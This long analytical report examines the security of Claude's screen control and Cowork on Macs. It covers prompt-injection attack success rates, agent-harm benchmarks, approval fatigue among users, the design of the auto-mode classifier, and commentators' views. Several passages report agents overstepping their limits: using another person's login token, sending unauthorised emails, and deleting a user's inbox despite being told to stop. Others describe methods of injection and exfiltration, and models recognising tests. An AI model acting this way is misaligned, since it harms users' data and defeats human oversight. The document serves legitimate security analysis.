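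The two figures for Opus 4.7 also show how misleading a single-attempt rate can be. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is exactly 0.1% and *n* is 100, that chance is about 9.5%. The rate Anthropic reports is little more than half of that.

Rounding could explain the whole difference. A true rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1%, and 100 independent attempts at 0.06% would succeed at least once about 5.8% of the time. The attempts may also not be independent. If 19 of 20 scenarios were immune to every attack and attacks on the other succeeded 2% of the time, the average single-attempt rate would again be 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the vulnerable one would have an 87% chance of at least one successful attack and the others would have none, so the overall rate would be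 about 4.3%.

This kind of dependence is clear where the single-attempt rate is higher. The table compares the results expected under independence with those testers found. It includes the first published results for Opus 4.5 on Agent Red Teaming, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Test | One attempt | More attempts, if independent | More attempts, as reported |
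|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Agent Red Teaming, 100 attempts | About 0.1% | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.5, Agent Red Teaming, 10 attempts | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Agent Red Teaming, 100 attempts | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control with extended thinking and safeguards, 200 attempts | 9.7% | Over 99.9% | 57.1% |

In the last row, all 200 attempts failed for more than 40% of the goals. Independent attempts would have achieved every goal long before the 200th, so some goals must have been far harder than others. The danger to a user therefore depends on what the attacker wants Claude to do. Some requests may fail however often the attacker repeats them, and others may succeed within a few tries.

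Attackers can also target many people at once, rather than one person repeatedly, by planting an instruction on a public web page. If the instruction works 0.1% of the time and 10,000 agents read it, the attacker can expect about ten successes, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Why results for the same company differ

Opus 4.6 did much better in two other tests reported in the same Anthropic system card. In coding environments, Shade never succeeded, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. In a browser test that Anthropic designed for products such as its Chrome extension and Cowork, an attacker had ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. With standard thinking and updated safeguards, at least one attempt succeeded in three scenarios (0.77%).

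Claude may be far safer in Chrome than on the rest of the screen, since the browser tools let it read a page as text as well as in screenshots. But these tests don't establish that, because they used different attackers and scenarios, and the browser attacker had ten attempts while the screen attacker had 200. Anthropic also counted only the browser injections that Claude viewed. A fair comparison would give one attacker the same goals in both settings.

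An older set of safeguards let attacks through in only one of the 389 browser scenarios. Anthropic replaced it with the set that let attacks through in three, because the new set raised about a fifteenth as many false alarms in real traffic. Constant false alarms would make the product tiresome to use, so a company will accept a few more successful attacks to avoid them.

Changes in scoring can affect the attack success rate as much as changes in the attacker. By the time Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 system card, the rate for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts had been revised from 63% to 16.5%. Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors, and Anthropic had stopped reporting direct injections, in which the user is the attacker, leaving only instructions hidden in outside content. On the corrected test, the rate for Opus 4.6 was 14.8% without extended thinking and 21.7% with it. Anthropic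 could not investigate why extended thinking made the model easier to attack because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios secret.

### Newer models

Later models have generally resisted prompt injection better, with at least one exception. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi writes that the model did somewhat worse than Opus 4.7 on prompt injection and computer use. He suspects that Anthropic had removed some of the relevant training because it encouraged dishonesty. Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, so a model can be very good at using a desktop and still be easier to hijack than its predecessor.

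Anthropic ranked its next large model, Mythos 5, between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on the safety tests for coding and computer use. Subscribers could use Fable 5, which is the same model with extra safeguards.

No attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, and a stronger attacker might do better, as one did against Opus 4.5. The scenarios also covered only the browser, which Claude tries before controlling the screen. On a general injection test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

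Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test Anthropic reports for it, but it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. The lower refusal rate matters most in attacks like Anthropic's phishing exercise, where the harmful request comes from the user.

### Harm without an attacker

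In tests before the launch, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could be too eager when coding or controlling a screen. It sometimes took risky actions without asking, and in rare cases it sent unauthorised emails to finish a task. Better instructions reduced this behaviour in coding, and Anthropic changed Claude Code accordingly, but instructions made no difference in screen control. A user who adds "ask me before sending anything" to a request may therefore get less protection than they expect.

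Staff who tried early versions saw similar behaviour outside screen control. One asked Claude to submit a code change on GitHub, but Claude was not logged in. Claude searched for a login token, found one that it knew belonged to someone else, and used it. A personal Mac can hold many logins, including those of other family members.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to overstep its limits. This claim is based on thousands of simulated scenarios, which may include screen control among other subjects.

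Academic researchers have studied similar failures using increasingly ordinary requests. Two tests from 2025, OS-Harm and RiOSWorld, included malicious users and planted instructions, and OS-Harm also covered harm that nobody intended. Several tests from 2026 use innocent requests and place the danger in the environment where the agent works.

*OSGuard* (2026), for example, takes tasks from OSWorld and keeps their instructions but changes the desktop so that a careless route to the goal becomes harmful. Every task can still be completed safely. The test checks the state of the computer to see whether the agent finished the job unsafely.

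*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* tests agents on two kinds of danger. In one, the task leads somewhere harmful, such as a phishing site. In the other, everything looks normal but carrying out the request does damage, as when an agent forwards a document containing passwords to someone outside the company. The paper shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a task when the instruction was openly harmful, but went along with a version of the same task in which the harm became apparent only during the work.

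Like the outside test, Anthropic's internal evidence indicates that a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out on a desktop. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 access to internal test reports and asked it to assess Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 concluded that the newer model's safeguards were noticeably weaker in screen control than in conversation, particularly when a harmful request looked like plausible office work. Anthropic considered the assessment largely fair. In Anthropic's own test of 112 malicious tasks, each run with standard and extended thinking, Opus 4.6 refused about 88% of the time without the additional safeguards.

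*SEAM* (November 2026) splits the danger between two screens, which makes it harder to see. Suppose the office manager asks Claude to order lunch for a visitor. The caterer's menu lists peanuts in one dish, and a calendar note mentions the visitor's allergy. Neither fact is alarming alone, so an agent has to connect them to avoid the dish. The scenarios involve allergies, drug interactions, pregnancy, accessibility and child safety. According to the paper's full title, agents "know the harm between screens, and commit it anyway", so an agent may have the relevant knowledge and still fail to act on it.

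*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice when a series of reasonable-looking steps adds up to something harmful. Attacks succeeded 73.63% of the time against Claude Code running Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder model instead of Claude. The result shows that Anthropic's software does not make every model safe, but it does not measure the attack success rate for Claude subscribers.

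It does not contradict Anthropic's 0% for coding either, because the model and the kind of attack were different. Similarly, *SEAM* avoids comparing harmful-action rates across benchmarks because each benchmark covers different harms.

### A Mac with years of files

Models increasingly recognise tests. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2) treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company does not estimate how the model's behaviour changes as a result, or even in which direction. The audit did not test screen control, but a simulated desktop with a few tidy files could easily look artificial to a model.

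A real Mac is much messier than a test environment. It may hold several folders with nearly the same name, three versions of one contract, old drafts addressed to the wrong person and a browser still logged in to a dozen services. The clutter makes mistakes more likely, and the logins make them more serious. None of the tests described here put Claude on a personal Mac that someone had used for years, with the owner's real accounts and approvals left over from earlier in the session.

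Controlled tests also cover far fewer tasks than a regular user would assign. A serious mistake that happened once in a thousand tasks would probably not appear in a single run of the 369 tasks in OSWorld-Verified, but someone who gave Claude five tasks a day would encounter it almost twice a year on average.

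## How closely people supervise Claude in practice

Many of Anthropic's safeguards work only if someone reads Claude's requests and watches what it does. Most evidence on whether people do this comes from Claude Code, where programmers approve typed commands. Office workers who let Claude click through applications in Cowork may behave differently.

### What the approval rate can show

Claude Code originally asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a figure of 97%.

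A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests probably deserved approval. A programmer who asks Claude to fix a bug has little reason to refuse when it asks to run the tests. Suppose Claude makes 1,000 requests, 70 of which the user should refuse. A user who reads every request and refuses those 70 has an approval rate of 93%. So does a user who refuses 70 at random, but that user lets through about 65 of the bad ones.

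One reason Anthropic suspects that many users approve actions by reflex is that they are much more critical of plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. People may pay more attention when they have something substantial to read, although they can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

### Tests with requests that people should refuse

A better way to measure attention is to slip in a clearly dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a coding environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

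About 17% of testers refused the command early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to permission requests as their number grows. However, the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't fully explain the approvals, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on. The testers had no code or accounts of their own at stake, so people may be more careful on their own computers. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most requests with automatic review.

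*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an independent experiment with people more like Cowork's intended users. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. Nearly nine in ten let the assistant phone the airport, which is fairly harmless, but about a third let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and about a third let it read private messages.

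The session had only 18 requests, so fatigue was probably not the main cause. The extra actions may have looked helpful. If so, asking less often would not solve the problem, because people can read a request and still misjudge it.

Programmers report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, most of whom used Claude Code, and 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate was nearly as high (61%) among developers who carefully checked the code that agents wrote. It was higher among those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents than among those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents.

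*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. People may be less careful in practice than these figures suggest, since they tend to describe their own habits favorably.

Inattention has contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval request gave too little information to judge the action. Some reports involved both problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind also expect attacks designed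 to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Asking less often

Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox for Claude Code. Inside it, Claude can read files and write in the project folder without asking, but it has no network access by default. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, so users can give each one more attention, and it limits the damage if they don't.

Screen control has no such sandbox. Instead, it limits requests by asking once for a whole application rather than for each click. That should cause less fatigue than a request for every command, and a request to use Mail is easier to understand than a line of code. Anthropic's engineers doubt that asking people to approve each command would suit Cowork at all, because many office workers can't tell what a command does.

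### New and experienced users

People supervise differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers data up to early 2026, new Claude Code users let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users who had completed about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.)

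Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise Claude, but by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. This is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct Claude (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the start. Anthropic warns that its findings come overwhelmingly from software work and may not apply elsewhere.

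Watching an agent on a screen is hard. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment with dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for a paid extra. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these tricks when supervising an agent than when working alone. Yet they noticed fewer of them. Asked whether they had noticed one, 66% answered "no" when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. The display made them divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions.

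Claude's background mode may further divide users' attention. A user who is writing a report while Claude works in another window may not be supervising Claude, even though they are at the Mac.

### Automatic review of actions

Software now makes many of the decisions that Anthropic used to leave to users. This feature is called auto mode in Claude Code and "Automatically approve" in Cowork. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first version, in which Claude can read files and edit those in the project folder without review. A classifier, which is a separate AI model, decides whether to allow most other actions, such as running a command or contacting a website.

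The classifier works in two stages. A quick check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one reasons about the flagged actions and lets most of the harmless ones through. Both stages receive the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the material Claude has read. Claude's explanations therefore can't affect the classifier's decision, and an instruction planted on a web page doesn't reach it. A separate scan checks what Claude reads for planted instructions and warns Claude about them.

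The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions when tested on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed about 17% of overeager actions, in which Claude tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. That estimate is based on 52 actions and has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

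The classifier did far better than people in the study with 1,053 testers, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. This is good evidence that automatic review beats careless clicking when a command is obviously dangerous, but weaker evidence about ambiguous cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that left the scope or the risk unclear, and Yan cites it as evidence that automated systems miss some actions that overstep the user's authority. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

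Many users had already stopped reviewing Claude's actions. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests bypassed, and for those users automatic review is a clear improvement. Automatic review became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most other Claude apps a week later.

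The 83% and 89% figures don't measure screen control. A typed command usually shows what Claude is about to do, but a click can't be interpreted without an image of the screen, so the check in Cowork can use the latest screenshot. This may expose the check to instructions an attacker has planted on the screen, which the Claude Code design was meant to prevent. It's also unclear how many clicks the check reviews, since Anthropic still warns that screen control lacks the permission checks that apply to other Cowork tools.

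### A task sent from a phone

Supervision becomes harder when the user leaves the Mac. Suppose a programmer on a train uses Dispatch to ask Claude to fix a bug in a Mac application and then click through it to test the fix. The details below come from Anthropic's documentation as of September 2026, before the company began retiring Dispatch.

The programmer must first switch on screen control and leave the Mac awake with the Claude app open. Dispatch classifies the request as programming work and starts a Claude Code session. When Claude needs the application, it requests approval through a notification on the programmer's phone. Dispatch reports results rather than each step, so the programmer may have to answer without knowing what is on the Mac's screen.

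The approval lasts 30 minutes, after which Claude has to ask again. Anthropic gives this limit only for Claude Code sessions that Dispatch starts. The limit stops a forgotten approval from staying valid all day, but at one click every ten seconds, Claude could click 180 times before the approval expired. A two-hour job could require four approvals for each application, and the programmer may check the fourth less carefully than the first.

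If Claude then goes wrong, nobody is at the keyboard to press Esc. The programmer would have to notice the problem from the phone and tell Claude to stop, and Claude might have finished by then. A written instruction is also less reliable than a key that cuts Claude off. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent, not Claude, to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox and kept going when she told it to stop.

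### Tasks that run with nobody watching

Scheduled tasks can start while the user is asleep. They now run on Anthropic's servers, so the user's computer has to be awake only for tasks that need it. Anthropic acknowledges that users can't monitor these tasks in real time and advises against scheduling anything that uses sensitive files, sends messages, makes purchases or is otherwise hard to undo.

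If a scheduled task needs an application that the user hasn't approved, someone has to answer a permission request. These requests frustrated the podcast host Jordan Wilson, but they also keep Claude out of unapproved applications while nobody is watching. An impatient user might choose Cowork's "Skip all approvals" setting, which leaves the deletion prompt as the only check on Claude's actions.

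The table shows what remains of each safeguard as the user moves further away.

| Safeguard | User at the Mac | User away with a phone | Nobody watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied applications | Active | Active | Active |
| Claude's training and the scan for planted instructions | Active | Active | Active |
| Automatic review, if switched on | Active | Active | Active, but nobody can settle doubtful cases |
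| Requests to use an application | User can check the screen first | User may answer without seeing the screen | Nobody answers |
| Esc key | Works | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Checking the result | Straight away | Possibly after the damage | Possibly after the damage |

When the user is away, the remaining safeguards are mostly ones that Anthropic built or that the user set up beforehand. The list of denied applications is the strongest of these, but it protects only people who fill it in. Yan's experiment suggests that many won't. When participants could set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, they chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules and "ask" for 114, and an "ask" rule is little use when nobody is there to answer.

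Planning is another form of supervision that doesn't require the user to stay. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) lists it among the ways programmers oversee agents, along with setting limits, watching the work and reviewing the result. Given how often Claude Code users reject plans, someone about to leave the Mac might supervise Claude better by reading its plan first than by answering its requests later from a phone.

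Reviewing the finished work is less reliable than it seems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes with no visible sign of failure. Participants missed defects in the work and were often highly confident in it anyway. A user who returns to a neat spreadsheet could easily overlook errors in the same way.

### Working while away and the advice to monitor

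In its launch post, Anthropic said that Claude could use the computer "while you're away", and suggested having it prepare a morning briefing while the user is on a train, or change code, run tests and submit the result for review. In the October 2026 version of its safety guide, Anthropic tells users to monitor Claude's actions, stay close to tasks with real-world consequences and stop at once if something seems wrong.

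Users can follow both pieces of advice only if they limit unattended work to tasks where a mistake would do little harm. The launch post doesn't specify which tasks need someone at the Mac.

One of its suggestions was to have Claude check the user's email every morning. The safety guide recommends summaries as a first scheduled task. But summarizing email is riskier if Claude has to open the mail program on the screen, possibly before the user is awake, than if it uses a read-only connector.

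## What outside commentators said about unattended control

Outside commentators disagreed about whether anyone should let Claude use a Mac unattended. Most of the hostile opinions came within two days of the launch from people who gave no sign of having tried screen control, while most of the favourable ones came from people who had used screen control or Dispatch.

### First reactions

Gruber (2026), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, commented the day after the launch. He thought "you're nuts if you try this on your actual Mac", with all your real data and files. But he admitted that he had thought the same about using many other new AI features until he tried them himself. His objection doesn't cover using Claude on a Mac that holds nothing important.

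AppleInsider, a news site about Apple products, went further on the same day. It advised readers to skip features that "really only serve to open up attack surfaces", meaning they give attackers more to exploit. It compared giving an AI access to a Mac's files to letting another person use the Mac, and doubted that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. The comparison understates one risk, since a person would probably be less likely than Claude to obey instructions in a stranger's email.

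Several launch reports cited experts without naming them. According to VentureBeat, Engadget reported a warning that agents can take dramatic actions quickly and with little notice, and that attackers can hijack them. Engadget's launch report contains no such warning, so VentureBeat may have meant another article. PetaPixel's *‘Claude, Resize These Photos’* (2026) credits a similar warning to CNET, and *You Can Now Let Claude Take Over Your Computer* (Small, 2026) also refers to "security experts". These reports may all rely on the same few people. The deleted family photos and the published attacks are better evidence for the warning than the number of outlets that repeated it.

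Readers were often harsher than reviewers. The most popular comment under MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude AI Can Now Use Your Mac While You're Away* (2026) thanked the site for the warning, and another called the feature "a virus you pay for". In *Anthropic is giving Claude the ability to use your Mac for you*, a thread on a forum for Mac enthusiasts, one member called unsupervised changes by an AI "suicidally reckless". A university teacher in the same thread wrote that many undergraduates had wrecked their laptops by installing OpenClaw, the open-source agent, and had to erase them. This account is second-hand and concerns a different product, but it does describe actual harm.

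### Willison's objection and Anthropic's answer

Simon Willison, the programmer whom PromptArmor quoted in January, tried Cowork before he criticised it. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) describes asking it which of his unpublished blog drafts were closest to ready. Claude found 46 recent drafts, ran 44 searches to check which he had already published, and gave what he called a good response, although one of its suggestions had already appeared elsewhere. He thought Cowork was a smart product.

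He objected that Anthropic could not fairly ask people who don't program to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. He credited Anthropic with honest warnings, but pointed out that no company can guarantee its filters will stop every future attack. He also admitted that he habitually ran Claude Code with its permission checks switched off. If a specialist in the subject does that, ordinary users are unlikely to be more careful.

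Willison made the same complaint on launch day in *Cowork*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News. Another member compared Anthropic's advice to telling people not to click on suspicious links, and expected it to work about as well. Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg replied within hours that Cowork ran code in a virtual machine containing only the folders the user had selected, and that there was "much more to do". Willison had already pointed out that, even with this protection, malicious instructions could still be used to steal any file the user had shared. PromptArmor demonstrated that kind of theft two days later.

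Anthropic's later design choices address part of the objection. In another Hacker News discussion, around the beginning of March, an Anthropic developer who gave his name as Felix, presumably Rieseberg, said that most people can't judge whether a script is safe to run, and that even people with the skill to judge grow tired of being asked. The virtual machine lets Cowork ask less often. In its account of containment, Anthropic made this a general rule that isolation should match the user's ability to supervise. For people who can't evaluate a request, it recommends a boundary that is always on and allows no exceptions.

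That is a concession to Willison on code, but screen control works outside the virtual machine. Under Anthropic's own rule, office workers should have the strongest isolation, but they have none when Claude clicks through their applications. Per-app approval partly compensates, because anyone can understand a request to use Mail.

By October, Anthropic was telling Cowork users that they shouldn't expect to check every command. It suggested they check instead whether Claude was opening files or websites they hadn't mentioned, or doing more than they had asked. People with no technical training can follow that advice. But the same page still tells users to monitor Claude for suspicious actions, wording that Willison criticised in January. Neither piece of advice helps when nobody is watching what Claude does.

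### The case for using it

Supporters valued the feature because it let work continue without them. One user on X who had tried it with Dispatch called it "exactly the feature I wanted", according to VentureBeat. Another, Gagan Saluja, said that combining scheduled tasks with screen control amounted to a background worker that could use any application. A MacRumors forum member liked being able to answer Claude's requests from elsewhere, because Claude had tended to ask for permission just after he left his desk and he would return to find no progress.

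In *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces*, published on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes using his phone to ask Claude whether a graph in one of his presentations was up to date. Claude opened the presentation and searched the computer for newer data. When he sent a link to a more recent paper, Claude downloaded it, cut out the new graph and put it on the slide. One website blocked a download along the way. Mollick found the results very impressive and usually good enough to save a lot of time.

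He mainly praised Dispatch, files and connectors. He called screen control impressive as an idea but "error-prone in practice". He said Claude had searched his "entire computer" for newer data, so its usefulness depended on the kind of access that worried Gruber.

One of Mollick's readers wrote that he could prepare for a meeting himself in seconds, but would have to check Claude's briefing three times because a small error could ruin an important meeting. He added that he would rather cancel any meeting unimportant enough for him to leave the preparation to an AI.

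After a month with Dispatch, Gioino found it most useful for small jobs that pile up between meetings, such as finding a file or preparing notes while lunch ran late. She found it unnerving to leave a laptop unlocked at the office so that Claude could work. Fortune's IT department had insisted that she use a tester laptop, so her month of use does not resolve Gruber's objection about a person's main Mac. Her article is also best not counted as an independent test of reliability.

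People who try a tool for a few weeks learn whether it saves them time, but much less about rare accidents. If one task in a thousand led to a serious mistake, someone who gave Claude five tasks a day would have only about a 14% chance of seeing one in a month. So the critics may have underestimated how useful Claude would be, and supporters could have had a good month with it even if it carried a serious risk.

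### Comparison with OpenClaw

Many commentators compared Claude with OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Willison notes in *11 posts tagged “general-agents”* that 196,000 people had starred OpenClaw on GitHub by mid-February, less than three months after its first code appeared.

MacRumors described OpenClaw as powerful but "notoriously tricky to configure safely", and Anthropic's version as more locked down because Claude asks before it uses a new application. AppleInsider thought Claude guided the user more, while OpenClaw offered more flexibility at considerable risk to the user's data. One Useful Thing called OpenClaw "a security nightmare" and Cowork safer but more limited.

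Mollick attributed Cowork's safety to its sandbox, which protects the Mac from code that Claude runs but not from what Claude does by clicking on the screen. When Claude controls the screen, its safety advantage over OpenClaw depends on other safeguards, such as the blocked applications and the scan for planted instructions.

The comparison is reassuring for someone who switches from a carelessly configured OpenClaw to Claude, because they probably take less risk than before. But someone who had no agent because OpenClaw was too difficult takes on a new risk. One X user was excited for these non-technical users, who didn't know how to set up OpenClaw or didn't want to. Willison thought Anthropic was asking too much of the same people.

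### Separate machines and other precautions

Willison's test for choosing precautions is what he calls the lethal trifecta. An agent can leak secrets when it has access to private data, reads content an attacker could have written, and can send data out. Removing any one of these makes theft much harder. In the Hacker News discussion, he preferred to remove the ability to send data out, but acknowledged that this makes an agent far less useful. Even downloading a file can leak information, because the web address Claude requests can contain private data. An agent that can't send data out can still do damage, for example by obeying a planted instruction to report German sales as 10% lower than they were.

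Screen control can easily combine all three. If Claude is allowed to use Mail, it can see private messages, read email from strangers and send a reply. Each precaution that commentators and Anthropic suggested removes only part of the danger.

| Precaution | What it protects | What stays exposed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate Mac | Files and logins on the main Mac | Any account the user signs in to on the second Mac | Another computer, and the work of moving files to it |
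| A separate user account on the same Mac | Most of the owner's files and saved logins | Any account the user signs in to there | Switching between accounts |
| A copy of macOS in a virtual machine | Files and logins outside it | Any account the user signs in to inside it | Disk space and technical skill |
| Low-stakes tasks only | Important work, from Claude's own mistakes | Everything else the approved applications can do | Many of the tasks most worth delegating |
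| A read-only connector in place of the screen | The service's data, from changes, and the rest of the screen, from view | Whatever Claude reads through the connector | No help with programs that lack one |

Running Claude on a separate Mac is the most direct answer to Gruber's objection. Willison reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy bought a Mac mini to experiment with such agents, and that an Apple Store employee told Karpathy the minis were selling fast. If Claude deletes a folder on the separate Mac, the family photos on the main Mac are safe, as long as the two don't sync files.

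But much of what people care about is in online accounts. If an office manager wanted Claude to order from a supplier using a second Mac, Claude would still need to sign in to the ordering program, and perhaps to the manager's email. It could still order 100 boxes instead of 10, or send the customer list to an attacker.

Summer Yue, the safety researcher whose OpenClaw agent deleted her email, was running it on a Mac mini, but this did not protect the messages because they were in her own email account. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction to wait for approval in the process. Her case is also a warning about building trust through small tasks, since an agent can pass a small test and fail on the same job at full size.

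Claude therefore needs separate accounts as well as a separate computer. A MacRumors forum member wanted a second Apple ID with no connection to personal data. A contributor to *Anthropic is giving Claude the ability to use your Mac for you* expected businesses to treat agents like employees, with their own logins. If the supplier's program allowed it, the manager could give Claude a login that can prepare orders but not submit them. The ordering program's records would then also show whether Claude or the manager had typed a number. However, this takes effort to set up, and Claude can't use anything the manager withholds.

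A commenter replying to Felix wrote that professionals might run agents on a separate Mac mini, but ordinary people wouldn't, and offices wouldn't give everyone two machines. A virtual machine avoids the extra hardware, but another commenter who had installed the Claude app in one couldn't get Cowork to start, because Cowork needed to create a second virtual machine inside the first. The October move to Anthropic's servers may have removed that obstacle for new tasks.

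Limiting Claude to low-stakes tasks needs no extra equipment, and Anthropic recommends starting that way. This works well against ordinary mistakes but less well against attacks, because the danger then comes from what the application can do. Even if Claude is only summarising a newsletter in the mail program, an instruction hidden in the newsletter could make it forward other messages. A read-only connector would prevent the forwarding, as long as Claude had no other way to send data. Such a connector is usually the best option for email and other services that offer one. An old accounting program without a connector still requires screen control, and there a separate account with limited rights would help more.

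Backups can restore deleted files, but they can't recall a leaked file or a sent email. On the day Cowork came out, a participant in the *Cowork* discussion predicted many stories of people ruining their computers, because Cowork kept no earlier versions to return to. Less than four weeks later, Cowork deleted Nick Davidov's family photos. A tested backup would have made that a small problem.

### Commentary later in 2026

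The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published one of the more detailed later critiques, *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* (Borah, 2026), on 8 July. Borah argues that companies can deploy Cowork safely, but not with its default settings. For screen control, he recommends starting with low-stakes tasks and blocking sensitive applications. He also suggests that companies consider switching screen control off until they can list the applications it may use. Borah works for Akto, which sells security products for AI agents, including the kind of monitoring he recommends.

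He points out a danger that most launch-week commentators missed. A planted instruction that succeeds once could make Claude create a scheduled task, which might then copy files to an attacker every night until someone found it. Users can look for tasks they don't recognise on Cowork's "Scheduled" page.

Some of his other claims go too far. Claude has to ask before it uses each application, but he says that screen control has no permission checks and that an attack could reach any open application. (CodeAnt AI reported a way around the permission check in Claude Code later in July.) The attack success rate of about 1% that Anthropic reports applies only to sessions that contain an attack, but he calls a successful attack a "statistical certainty" because companies run thousands of sessions a day. If one session in a thousand contained an attack, a company with 5,000 sessions a day could expect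 a successful one about every 20 days, which is still too often for most companies.

Mollick remained in favour. In a July guide to AI products, which Willison quotes, he wrote that the most powerful way to use AI was to give it access to your computer.

Of the critics, Willison came closest to changing his position, though about Claude Code and not screen control. When Anthropic introduced automatic review of Claude's actions on 24 March, Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he was unconvinced by defences that rely on AI, because they don't behave the same way every time. He wanted a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network access.

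By 8 August, Willison fully accepted that automatic review was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He was responding partly to a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code. The test covered only 72 scenarios, so attacks could still work in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

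Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and described an attack that he didn't think automatic review could stop. A software package could include instructions to download files before running the tests, using a command that secretly copied the user's data to an attacker. The command would look like a normal step in the job to both Claude and the reviewing model. He still preferred to keep agents away from any data or tools that could cause harm.

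Gruber and AppleInsider do not appear to have revisited their verdicts.
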